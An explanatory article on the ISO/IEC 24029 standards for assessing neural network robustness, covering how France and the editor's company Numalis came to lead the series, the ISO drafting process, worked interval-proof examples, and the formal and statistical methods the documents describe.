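# French and European research programmes behind the ISO/IEC standards on neural network robustness

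## What is a robustness standard, and what can a proof about a neural network establish?

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, which learn their behaviour from examples. Robustness is the ability of a network to maintain its level of performance when its inputs or conditions vary. For example, a camera system that recognises pedestrians in sunshine should still recognise them in drizzle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish the series jointly. The first part, from 2021, gives an overview of assessment techniques. The second, from August 2023, covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques that prove or disprove that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined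 set.

France promoted the ISO/IEC series on neural network robustness, and the head of a French verification company edited it. Two French research programmes, DEEL and Confiance.ai, worked on the same problem for makers of aircraft, cars, energy systems and defence equipment. How far the programmes shaped the standards depends partly on who decides what goes into an ISO/IEC document and partly on what a mathematical proof about a neural network can show.

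### How ISO and IEC make a document

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented by a national body that proposes standards, comments on them and votes. France's national body is AFNOR. The two organisations work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the standards on artificial intelligence. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017 and its secretariat is the American institute ANSI. Some outside organisations take part without a vote, including EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes a programme of work that ranges from basic terminology and data to trustworthiness and applications.

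Working groups draft the standards. Filip (2024) wrote *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* as convenor, or leader, of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. Under the Directives, the ISO/IEC (2026) rulebook for all such work, national bodies appoint a group's experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and not as delegates. A project leader manages each document. There may also be an editor, who updates the text, checks it against the drafting rules and must follow the group's instructions. Both the project leader and the editor must set national positions aside. An editor therefore has considerable influence over wording and structure, but no authority to insert anything the group has not agreed.

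A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. The proposer nominates the project leader and is supposed to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline, so a country that moves early has some influence over what the text covers. But two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal, and four or five countries must promise to provide experts.

The working group revises the working draft until its experts agree, then sends it to the members of the subcommittee as a committee draft. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. This is their main chance to change the technical content, and the committee has to answer every comment. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, so a lone objector has no veto.

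The next stage is the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard. National bodies vote on it over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Negative votes without technical comments do not count. If the draft needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC can publish it directly. Otherwise, a final draft, whose technical content can no longer change, goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds.

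These rules have applied since 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) gave its members for replacing the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements with a single edition. The 24029 documents were developed under earlier versions of the rules, including, in the year the second part appeared, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023). Some thresholds were different then, and according to an older summary of the stages, ISO required only a simple majority for a new proposal. The common rules of 2026 also introduced the project editor as an optional role, though 24029 had an editor well before that.

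The two published parts of the series differ in status. The first is a technical report, which may contain only information, not requirements, recommendations or permissions. Under the current Directives, a simple majority is enough to publish one. The second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is an International Standard, which may contain both requirements, expressed with "shall", and recommendations, expressed with "should". It requires users to describe the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs to the network, by clearly defined attributes. One such attribute is the smallest face, in pixels, that a face detector has to handle. The standard also recommends that the training data represent what the network will encounter in use. ISO standards are voluntary, so even the requirements are binding only when a company, a customer or a law makes compliance with the standard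 a condition.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on artificial intelligence called JTC 21, which has a Danish secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts international standards from bodies such as SC 42 and writes its own where European law or policy calls for them, in particular for the EU's AI Act.

ISO and CEN can also develop a text together under the Vienna Agreement. KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, a guide from a German commission on occupational safety, explains that one committee, generally the one at ISO, takes the lead and works by its own rules. The other may send up to four observers, who pass comments between the committees, and the two sides vote in parallel. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement, and CEN-CENELEC's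 *ISO and IEC* covers both agreements. SC 42 prepared the second part of 24029 in collaboration with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, so the European committee had a formal connection to the text before it was published.

### Local robustness as a formula

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel intensities and the outputs are scores, one for each label, such as "car" or "airplane". The decision is the label with the highest score. The function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has set the weights, the function no longer changes, and one can reason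 about it as one would about any other function.

Local robustness is a property of this function around one input x. For a chosen distance ε, it holds if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: decision(x′) = decision(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest change in any single number. With ε = 0.1, all the pixels may then change at once, each by up to 0.1 in either direction. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods for neural networks, give almost the same formula but put the true label on the right-hand side, so a network that is consistently wrong around x does not pass. An input within distance ε of x that gets a different label is an adversarial example. In their example, recolouring one pixel green in a dashboard photograph changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. They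 acknowledge that this is arguably artificial.

A tester would check the property by drawing inputs near x and running the network on each. Ten thousand runs without a failure are good evidence that failures are rare among inputs drawn in that way. But the formula covers every x′, which is too many to run. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or change by one step up or down, there are 3 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish between demonstrating that a system keeps its performance, which can be done with statistical analysis, and proving it, which requires formal analysis. They present the two as complementary.

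A proof gives certainty, but only about a narrow claim. In ISO/IEC's example, the property is that every rotation of one particular car image by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". A proof of this does not apply to the next car image in the test set. A global property would cover all possible inputs, but someone has to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible when each input has a meaning of its own, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and much harder when each input is the brightness of one pixel among thousands. A proof also cannot show whether a distance of ε fairly describes fog or a dirty lens, so the engineer who chose ε has to justify that separately.

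### A proof by hand

A network small enough for pencil and paper is sufficient to show how such a proof works, and how it can fail. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), as in the running example of Kwiatkowska and Zhang. The output is a single number,

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.7,

which is the margin by which the current decision beats its rival. If m turns negative, the decision flips. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 1 + 1 − 1.7 = 0.3. Suppose now that each input may move by up to ε. Does the decision hold throughout?

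The simplest way to answer is to calculate with intervals, replacing the single number at each step with a range that is sure to contain every possible value. This is an elementary case of abstract interpretation, a formal method that analyses a program or network on a whole set of inputs at once.

If ε = 0.05, then x₁ lies in [0.95, 1.05] and x₂ in [−0.05, 0.05]. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds shows that x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has the same range. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves the values unchanged. The margin m is the sum of these two values minus 1.7, so it lies in [0.1, 0.5]. These few additions prove that the margin is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the given ranges.

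For ε = 0.1, the same steps give [0.8, 1.2] for each of the two terms and [−0.1, 0.7] for m. The interval for m includes negative values, so the proof fails and the result is inconclusive. The network is in fact robust at this distance. Both terms are positive here, so x₂ cancels out and m = 2x₁ − 1.7, which is at least 0.1 when x₁ is at least 0.9. The interval calculation does not show this because it treats the two terms as unrelated. The first term reaches its minimum of 0.8 only if x₂ is −0.1, and the second only if x₂ is +0.1, so no single input can produce both minimums. More precise methods keep track of such links but require more computation.

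For ε = 0.2 the intervals give [−0.5, 1.1], which is again inconclusive on its own. But the input (0.8, 0) is within the allowed distance and has a margin of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.7 = −0.1, so it is a counterexample to the property.

The exact limit is easy to find here. Since m = 2x₁ − 1.7, the decision holds up to ε = 0.15, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Intervals can prove robustness only up to half that radius, 0.075. For networks of practical interest, computing the exact radius is intractable, so tools look for upper and lower bounds instead.

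Testing can miss failures when ε is near the limit. At ε = 0.151 the property is false, but the inputs that break it form a thin strip covering about a third of one per cent of the square of allowed inputs. A tester who draws 100 inputs uniformly at random from that square has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

ISO/IEC describe the classical use of formal methods in the same terms. The analyst writes a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The interval method is sound, in the vocabulary of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, because the property holds whenever the method reports a proof. It is not complete, because its result is sometimes inconclusive. A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time, but the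 time needed is a problem on large networks. A counterexample can be as useful to a developer as a proof, since it is a concrete input that anyone can run and inspect.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that formal verification was already established practice for conventional software and hardware. It appealed most where one avoidable failure could do serious harm. Industries that relied on it wanted the same guarantee for neural networks once they planned to use them. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data, and no reviewer can check it line by line.

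## How did France come to lead the ISO/IEC 24029 series?

France's lead in the series began with an early project edited by a French expert. In January 2019, Wael William Diab, the American chair of SC 42, presented the subcommittee's ten projects at a workshop in Geneva, including a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. The report's editor was Arnault Ioualalen, the head of Numalis, a French company that sells software for analysing such networks. According to Numalis, he is the editor of every document in the series. The French state gave AFNOR a mandate to promote standards for trustworthy AI only in May 2021, two months after ISO and IEC published the report.

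### What "AFNOR-led" means

The series is "AFNOR-led" only in the sense that France promoted the project and supplied its editor. SC 42 owns the texts. The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of Part 2 on which national bodies voted, credits SC 42 with preparing the document and names no country or individual. SC 42's secretariat is at ANSI, where Heather Benko was secretary in 2019. The working group on trustworthiness, which drafts the texts, had an Irish convenor, David Filip, and an Irish secretary, Barry Smith. AFNOR was one of 22 participating members, each with one vote.

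The evidence that Ioualalen was editor is stronger than the evidence that France promoted the project. SC 42's chair publicly named Ioualalen as editor. The claim that France was behind the project comes from Ioualalen's own company, Numalis, whose *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) called Part 1 the first AI standard "pushed by France". Numalis has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because the country that proposes a project normally nominates its leader.

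Interest in the subject extended beyond France. JTC 1's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* records that JTC 1 created SC 42 by unanimous resolution in October 2017, with France among the countries in favour. SC 42 set up a study group on trustworthiness under Filip. By January 2019 the group had completed a report on robustness, SC 42 had accepted it, and the group's remaining subjects had passed to the working group drafting 24029. So SC 42 was studying robustness before the French project started, or at least in parallel with it.

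France's share of the work was not unusual. Of the ten projects in January 2019, Americans edited three, British experts two and a French expert one. In the same working group, Orit Levin of the United States was editing a general report on trustworthiness, and Jutta Williams, also of the United States, was editing one on bias. Editorships can change hands, and by March SC 42 had issued a call for an editor for the bias report. Ioualalen remained editor for robustness through several documents, which probably gave him more influence over the series than any single appointment would have.

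### From proposal to publication

Diab listed Part 1 as an editor's draft in both presentations. In March 2019 Diab still listed it as a new project, without a part number. Neither presentation gives the date of the proposal or the result of the vote on it. ISO/IEC published the 31-page report on 10 March 2021, so the work took at least two years and two months.

BSI, the British national body, published the text of the proposal for Part 2 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a notice inviting public comment. The notice does not include a date, the proposer's name or the votes. The proposal refers to the earlier report as "24029-1", but SC 42 was still calling it 24029 in March 2019, so the plan for a second part is probably later than that.

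According to the proposal, nobody can test every input to a network, and proofs are difficult in practice because an engineer has to know which property the system needs, how to express it in terms a formal method can handle, and which method suits it. The proposed document was to give guidance on these choices.

The proposal mentions the trust of "the public or the industry" in general terms. Its argument is not specific to aircraft, cars or weapons, and it does not restrict the work to small networks. Ioualalen, the editor, described a narrower use at a conference of the French association AFNET in February 2020. According to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen's intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020), he spoke about using formal methods to validate robustness and so increase confidence in AI within "systems with high safety requirements". He was thus publicly linking robustness to safety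 more than a year before the state gave AFNOR its mandate.

The wording changed as the project moved through the committee. The proposed title was "Formal methods methodology", and the scope was how to "manage and put in place" formal methods. By 2022 the title had become "Methodology for the use of formal methods" and the scope how to "select, apply and manage" them. The proposal defined robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any conditions", which no engineer could demonstrate. The introduction to the 2022 draft replaced this with "under varying conditions". The two texts do not show who asked for these changes.

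National bodies voted on the draft from 12 July to 4 October 2022, the usual twelve weeks. BSI released it for comment in Britain on 21 July, as a draft that was also to become a British and European standard. BSI's *Information technology*, a later notice on the document's European adoption, shows that the draft passed but does not give the vote count. Under the approval thresholds, if only the 22 participating members of early 2019 had voted, at least 15 would have had to approve, and six negative votes would have blocked it.

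The document then reached the final-draft stage in January 2023. ISO and IEC can skip that stage when a draft needs no technical changes, so the extra step suggests that comments from national bodies led to such changes. ISO/IEC published the 23-page Part 2 on 1 August 2023.

Numalis's website gives different dates, 2019 for Part 1 and 2021 for Part 2. ISO and IEC, which publish the standards, both list March 2021 for Part 1 and August 2023 for Part 2. Part 1 was still a draft in 2019.

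Work on Part 3, which covers statistical methods, began on 22 August 2023, according to DIN, the German national standards body. By June 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as a Draft International Standard with voting closed. ISO/IEC also registered a preliminary project for a Part 5 in May 2024, on whether the methodology can be applied to AI algorithms other than neural networks. The series began with a French expert in formal methods and has since moved towards the testing techniques most engineers already use, and towards other kinds of AI.

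### The editor's company and the limits on an editor

Numalis describes itself as a software company that makes neural networks "reliable and explainable". Its product, Saimple, analyses the robustness and explainability of AI systems and documents the results. The company therefore has a direct commercial interest in the standards that its head edits. Numalis argues that companies need tools to achieve robustness because organisational measures alone are not enough, and it does so on the same web page that presents Ioualalen's work as editor. It then offers Saimple as a way to comply with standards, "particularly those setting robustness requirements".

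Such interests are common in standardization, because the people who know a technique well enough to write about it often sell it. Numalis describes Ioualalen's role as editor as helping to achieve international consensus and raising awareness of the documents abroad. Raising awareness is closer to advocacy than anything in the ISO/IEC rules for editors.

The ISO/IEC procedure limited what Ioualalen could do, since the working group had to agree on the text and national bodies could comment on it at two stages. Germany's national committee on trustworthiness, for example, is responsible for following the current work on Part 3, and the AI committee at Britain's BSI handled Part 2.

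The 2022 draft covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking, so a competitor of Numalis with a different technique could still use the standard. Other experts would also have had many opportunities to object if Ioualalen had tried to write a specification for one product.

These safeguards work less well against a bias in the choice of subject. An expert who disagrees with a paragraph can propose another, but a country that doubts whether formal methods deserve their own standard has to oppose the whole project. SC 42 published the standard on formal methods first and began the one on statistical methods three weeks later. This order matches the editor's interests and is hard to explain by demand, since statistical testing applies to more networks. The reason could also be technical, because formal methods were less familiar and engineers arguably needed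 more help with them.

Few names of non-French contributors are public, because ISO and IEC do not credit individual drafters. Filip and Smith ran the working group during the early drafting, and Levin, Williams and Peter Deussen of Germany edited other documents in the group. There is no record of which of them, if any, wrote or revised passages of 24029.

### The Grand Défi and AFNOR's mandate

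While Part 2 was in preparation, the French government began to treat AI standards as a matter of industrial policy. It did so through a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of state programme that funds breakthrough innovation in fields the government considers strategic. This one was meant to secure and certify AI-based systems and make them reliable. The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), a government office, ran it with money from two public investment plans.

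The programme had three pillars, according to the French news site ActuIA, which were research, applications and standardization. The Confiance.ai consortium was responsible for the technology and its applications, and the standards body AFNOR for the standards, according to *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by AFNOR and Hub France IA, an association of AI companies.

AFNOR's mandate was to create "the normative environment of trust" for the tools and processes used to certify critical systems based on AI. It had to draw up a national strategy, bring more French companies and researchers into the committees, and increase France's capacity to promote standards that served its interests. According to ActuIA, the state contributed €1.2 million. Cédric O, then the minister responsible for digital affairs, described trusted AI as AI for critical systems, and mentioned autonomous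 cars, aeronautics and space. French policy therefore focused on safety-critical industry more explicitly than the proposal for Part 2 had.

AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations and experts in the summer of 2021 and used the results to write a roadmap with six axes. The first was to develop standards on trust, with priority for security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness. AFNOR planned to define each of these and set technical requirements, metrics and controls for it. The second axis covered governance and risk management, and the third covered human supervision and incident reporting. AFNOR also wanted standards on the competence of certification bodies and on digital tools such as simulation, and it promised to make standards easier to find and use.

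The earlier the roadmap was published, the more of the series it could have shaped. The report by AFNOR and Hub France IA dates it to March 2021, the month in which Part 1 appeared. That cannot be right, because *IA* (Fauroux, 2025), a set of slides by a regional representative of AFNOR, dates the mandate to May 2021 and the consultation to that summer, and describes the programme of work as a result of the consultation. ActuIA reported the roadmap's publication as recent on 25 April 2022, so the roadmap dates from between late summer 2021 and April 2022. "March 2021" may be a mistake for March 2022.

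When the roadmap came out, Patrick Bezombes, then chair of the French standardization committee on AI, urged start-ups and smaller companies to take part, arguing that the committees' choices would affect their core business. Ioualalen, by contrast, managed an international text and had to set French positions aside. Bezombes later had an international role too. StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standards experts, lists him as a convenor in connection with Part 3 but does not name the group.

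AFNOR had reason to look for more participants. With Hub France IA, it held two introductory sessions in June and July 2022, which drew 112 attendances, and nine more sessions between October 2022 and April 2023, which drew 251. The organisers judged that companies using AI knew nothing about standards. AI suppliers worried about the cost of buying and implementing them. The later sessions covered risk, ethics, law and environmental impact, but none was specifically about the robustness of neural networks. The outreach came too late to have much effect on the text of Part 2, because voting on the draft opened on 12 July 2022, the day of the second introductory session.

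### Standards and programmes side by side

The table compares the dates of the series with those of the French programmes. The last column gives only what can be concluded from the order of events.

| Date | ISO/IEC 24029 series | French programmes and policy | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Part 1 is an editor's draft, with Ioualalen as editor | DEEL is at work during 2019 | DEEL's researchers could have contributed ideas to Parts 1 and 2 |
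| March 2021 | ISO and IEC publish Part 1 | Confiance.ai starts in the course of 2021 | Confiance.ai could use Part 1, but could hardly have shaped it |
| May 2021 | Part 2 is probably in drafting | The state gives AFNOR its mandate | AFNOR could support French work on Part 2 |
| Summer 2021 to April 2022 | SC 42 prepares the draft of Part 2 | AFNOR consults 260 participants and publishes its roadmap | The roadmap could affect comments on Part 2 and plans for Part 3 |
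| July to October 2022 | National bodies vote on Part 2 | AFNOR and Hub France IA begin their outreach | Late comments on Part 2 only |
| August 2023 | ISO and IEC publish Part 2; work on Part 3 begins | Confiance.ai continues | Confiance.ai could contribute to Part 3 and apply Part 2 |
| December 2023 | CEN and CENELEC adopt Part 1 | | Part 1 becomes available as a European document |

The dates suggest that a French specialist in formal methods took on the subject while SC 42 was new, and that the state later adopted a policy that suited the work already in progress. The Grand Défi cannot explain why the series exists or why a Frenchman edits it, since both were settled more than two years before AFNOR received its mandate. It could have helped with the later stages of Part 2, when French experts had public backing and a national strategy that prioritised robustness. But neither Fauroux's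 slides nor ActuIA's article on the roadmap mentions 24029, and Numalis does not mention DEEL or Confiance.ai in its notices about the series.

France has since extended this policy to standards in general. The CCPN, the government's coordinating committee for standards, drew up the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, which treats standards as a means of industrial power. In the foreword, Sébastien Martin, the minister delegate for industry, argues that whoever writes standards shapes markets. The committee ranks France fourth in the world by the number of technical secretariats it holds, and wants the country to take an active part in SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21.

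The strategy's goals for AI are broader than those of the Grand Défi and include European ethical principles, sustainability, transparency, risk management and fundamental rights. Its passage on AI does not mention robustness or formal methods. The CCPN also wants to produce strategic standards in less than twelve months, about half the time Part 1 spent in drafting after January 2019. It warns that many experts now active in standardization are close to retirement and that their knowledge could be lost, a practical concern for the series because it has depended on the same editor from the start.

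## What do the ISO/IEC 24029 documents ask an assessor to do?

An assessor who follows the series has to describe the inputs a neural network will receive, state how the network should respond to them, choose a method to check that it does, and document the result. The organisation that uses the network decides how much robustness is enough.

### The overview in Part 1

Part 1 classifies the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Statistical methods, the most common, measure performance on specified datasets, so another assessor can repeat the measurement. Formal methods prove that a property holds over a domain, for example that a system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, use experiments, observation and expert judgement, and their results are not always reproducible. In practice, assessors combine methods because each covers only some aspects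 of robustness.

The workflow has six steps. The assessor states the robustness goals and chooses metrics for them, writes a test protocol, runs the tests, analyses the outcomes, interprets them, and decides whether the network has met the goals. If it has not, the assessor goes back to whichever step was deficient. For the protocol's contents, ISO/IEC refer to the plan that researchers write before a clinical investigation of a medical device. Choosing the metrics in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering one later. But the assessor may modify metrics after a failure, so this protection works only if the protocol records the changes.

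Robustness goals have to be specific. ISO/IEC give an example of a goal that is too vague, which only requires a trained network to cope with inputs unlike its training data. A network could pass on unusual inputs from its own domain and fail on inputs from a completely different one. The improved version limits the inputs to the same domain, allows both realistic and hypothetical ones, and names the metrics. A metric could be the largest error for a network that estimates a number, or the share of real positives it finds for a classifier. The assessor applies the metric to a reference dataset and then to data from changed conditions. The network counts as robust if the drop in performance is "sufficiently low", but Part 1 does not give a figure for this.

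Formal methods are best suited to proving stability, which is not the same as robustness. A classifier that labels every picture "car" is stable but useless. Another classifier may get 95 of 100 pictures right in sunshine and 95 right in rain, but fail on different pictures each time, so its level of performance holds even though some of its answers change. ISO/IEC regard stability as a strong indicator of robustness, but acknowledge that a system can have either property without the other. An assessor who proves stability therefore also needs to measure performance.

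Part 1 has two informative annexes, one on data perturbation and one on the principle of abstract interpretation. GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian adoption of Part 1, includes the full bibliography, which lists two 1970s papers by Patrick and Radhia Cousot, who developed abstract interpretation, and later work on shapes called octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes. Unlike intervals, these shapes record relations between numbers. Other entries cover applications to aircraft, car and space software.

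### How Part 2 describes the domain

ISO/IEC 24029 recommends bounding the attributes that describe the domain. In its face-detection example, faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70 per cent of the face is typically visible. Performance declines when the camera is more than 30 degrees above the face or more than 20 degrees below it.

A domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Colour images with n pixels and 256 levels for each of the three colours form a bounded domain of at most 256 to the power of 3n images. English sentences form an unbounded domain, but a developer can still limit the length of each sentence. Attributes can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a text or the connections in a graph. A developer can generate new inputs from an existing one by changing its attributes, such as the angle of a picture.

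### Four properties and their criteria

The ISO/IEC 24029 documents define four robustness properties and a criterion for each. They specify what a criterion should state, sometimes as a requirement ("shall") and sometimes as a recommendation ("should").

| Property | What it concerns | What the criterion has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same across the domain | It "shall" define the domain, the output values and the expected property | A car image keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees |
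| Sensitivity | How much the output varies across the domain | It "shall" define the domain and the thresholds of variation | No specific case, but regression and interpolation suit it well |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | It "should" present the domain and the expected results, or at least a way to evaluate them | The pixels of the wheels justify the label of a vehicle |
| Reachability | Which states a system can reach when the network controls it | It "should" hold for a given set of initial states | An aircraft avoids collision states |

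An assessor can ask about stability in a closed-ended form ("does the decision hold at this distance?") or an open-ended one ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For a single input, the answer to the open-ended question is the maximal safe radius. To prove that a network keeps performing when its inputs are noisy, the assessor "shall" express a stability property. Someone has to know the right answer beforehand, at least roughly. In chaotic systems, a tiny change in the input is supposed to change the output, so ISO/IEC advise against using stability for them except to compare networks.

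Sensitivity suits networks whose output ought to change. A network that estimates an aircraft's distance from a runway should give a new number when the aircraft moves, but its estimate should not jump by 500 metres when one pixel changes. The criterion would set the largest acceptable jump. Part 2 defines sensitivity as the extent to which outputs vary, but one note confusingly describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. "More likely" would fit the definition. AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), the Azerbaijani adoption of Part 2, repeats the note unchanged.

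Assessing relevance requires human judgement, because a formal method can establish how strongly each input affects the output but not whether the resulting ranking is acceptable. ISO/IEC expect experts to disagree, since two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable. They recommend agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. They also recommend checking relevance wherever a human could do the network's task, because this check can show that the network performs well for the right reasons. For example, a system that predicts engine faults should treat an overheating alarm as a reason to expect a fault.

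Reachability covers a sequence of decisions. It requires a model of how each action changes the state of the environment. If the environment is deterministic, the analysis shows whether the system can reach the states in question. If it is random, the analysis gives the probability of reaching them. The assessor can fix the initial states or use a formal method to find those from which the system is safe. For the aircraft, this is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know than any property of a single input. But the proof does not cover encounters outside the model, such as one where another aircraft turns faster than the model allows.

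The clauses on the domain and the four properties set no required threshold, minimum perturbation or pass mark. All their figures, including the 5 degrees, are examples. Two companies could therefore both meet the requirements for a stability criterion, even if one proved stability for rotations of up to 5 degrees and the other only up to half a degree. A single threshold for all systems would make little sense, because a change of 0.1 means something different for a pixel than for an engine temperature. But a customer who asks only for compliance with Part 2 will not learn from that compliance whether the property was demanding.

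Part 2 is stricter about comparisons. An assessor who uses stability, sensitivity or relevance to compare two networks must check that both perform the same task, and that the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective for both. Otherwise a developer could make a network look better by testing it on an easier domain.

### Networks and methods

Part 2 describes verification techniques for four architectures, including piecewise linear and binarized networks. Piecewise linear networks, which ISO/IEC considered the majority of networks in 2023, use functions such as ReLU, whose graphs consist of straight segments. In binarized networks, the activations have only two possible values, so an analyst can translate the whole network into a Boolean formula, a statement made of true-or-false variables. Software that solves such formulas can look for a counterexample.

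Recurrent networks process sequences and carry an internal state from one step to the next. An assessor can train a simpler machine with a finite number of states to imitate the network, then check the imitation. The result applies to the original network only as far as the imitation is accurate. Transformers relate each part of an input to the others through self-attention, which ISO/IEC consider the hardest part to verify. ISO/IEC describe a method that splits each layer into simpler operations. They acknowledge that formal methods can be hard to scale but still consider them applicable to all types of neural networks.

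Part 2 names solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as methods. A solver receives the network, the domain and the negation of the desired property as a set of constraints. Any input that satisfies all of them is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so 30 of them can produce up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Abstract interpretation avoids checking the combinations one by one, but gives some inconclusive results. Reachability analysis follows the network and its environment together over several steps.

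Part 2 defines model checking only as the "formal expression of a theory", which is little help to an engineer. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), a paper on a verification tool, describes it more clearly as a method that represents a program as a set of states with transitions between them and checks whether this model satisfies a formal property.

According to the contents list in AZSTAND's edition, Part 2 classifies verifiers by whether they are complete, whether they are deterministic, whether they use the network's internal structure or only its inputs and outputs, and whether they reason about real numbers or computer arithmetic. The last distinction matters because computers round numbers, so a proof about real numbers may fail on a chip that stores each weight with only a few digits, especially if the proof holds by only a small margin.

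### A stability criterion for a runway detector

Imagine a detector that receives a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels from an aircraft's nose camera and returns the label "runway" or "no runway". The detector and its results are invented. A stability criterion for one test image, with the method and result added, could look like this:

- Domain: all images that differ by at most 2 of 256 brightness levels in each pixel from a given daylight image, taken 3 km from the runway.
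- Output values: "runway" and "no runway".
- Property: the detector returns "runway" for every image in the domain.
- Method: abstract interpretation, followed by a complete solver if the result is inconclusive.
- Result: proof. The score for "runway" is at least 0.8 higher than the score for "no runway" throughout the domain.

Part 2 requires the criterion to define the first three items. The domain is bounded, because each pixel can take at most five values.

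Suppose the engineer now allows a change of 4 levels. Abstract interpretation gives an inconclusive lower bound of −0.3 for the difference in scores, and the solver then finds an image that the detector labels "no runway". The detector is therefore stable at 2 levels but not at 4, and the engineer would have to check 3 separately.

This analysis covers only one image. The engineer might repeat it on 1,000 test images and obtain 930 proofs, 50 counterexamples and 20 cases in which the solver ran out of time. The requirements for a stability criterion do not specify whether proofs for 93 per cent of the images are enough. The analysis would cover fog only if the domain included fog density as an attribute.

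### Tasks during the life cycle

Part 2 assigns tasks to four stages of a network's life. During design and development, the assessor identifies the features the network recognises and checks separability, which AZSTAND translates as the ability to divide inputs into classes. During verification and validation, the assessor covers parts of the input domain and measures the impact of perturbations. The runway criterion would belong to this stage.

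When a company deploys a network, it may adapt it to different hardware, which can change the precision of the network's arithmetic or the order of its calculations. Either change can affect robustness. Once the network is in operation, the assessor examines its robustness on the domain where people actually use it and looks for changes over time. If the runway camera ages and its images become noisier, a proof for 2 brightness levels may no longer cover normal use.

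### Part 3 and statistical testing

The draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed it at stage 40.60, the close of voting, so the text could still change.

The draft gives a methodology for assessing robustness with statistical methods. ISO/IEC present these as a way to explore a wide range of conditions, while formal methods cover local variations. An assessor needs to state the expected behaviour precisely before using a formal method, but can sometimes run a statistical test without such a statement because the choice of data already reflects what the assessor expects. The draft also repeats Part 1's definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", but in practice its requirements concern circumstances that the organisation has to specify.

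The organisation has to set and document robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project. It also has to set and justify thresholds, at the latest during design and development. During verification and validation, it has to test each kind of perturbation separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations. For the runway detector, this would mean testing rain and low sun separately, then together. In operation, the organisation has to collect new data and apply the original thresholds to them regularly, and more often if the risk is high. If the network continues to learn, the organisation has to test it on both old and new data, since it can improve on the new data and get worse on the old.

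ISO/IEC distinguish robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, background noise falls inside the domain and Austrian German falls outside it. Overall performance may also change when the mix of familiar inputs changes, for example if 80 per cent of speakers are men but the developer designed the system for equal numbers of men and women. Organisational measures can also contribute to robustness. For example, a system may detect an unfamiliar input and hand control to an operator, in which case the assessor tests how reliably it detects such inputs.

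The simplest method measures a drop in performance. If the runway detector finds 98 per cent of runways in clear weather and 91 per cent in haze, the drop is 7 percentage points. The detector passes if the organisation set a limit of 10 points, but fails if the limit was 5. Another method applies a known change to each input and counts wrong responses. In one of the draft's examples, the tester swaps neighbouring characters in a text to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output stays the same. The tester does not need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares outputs.

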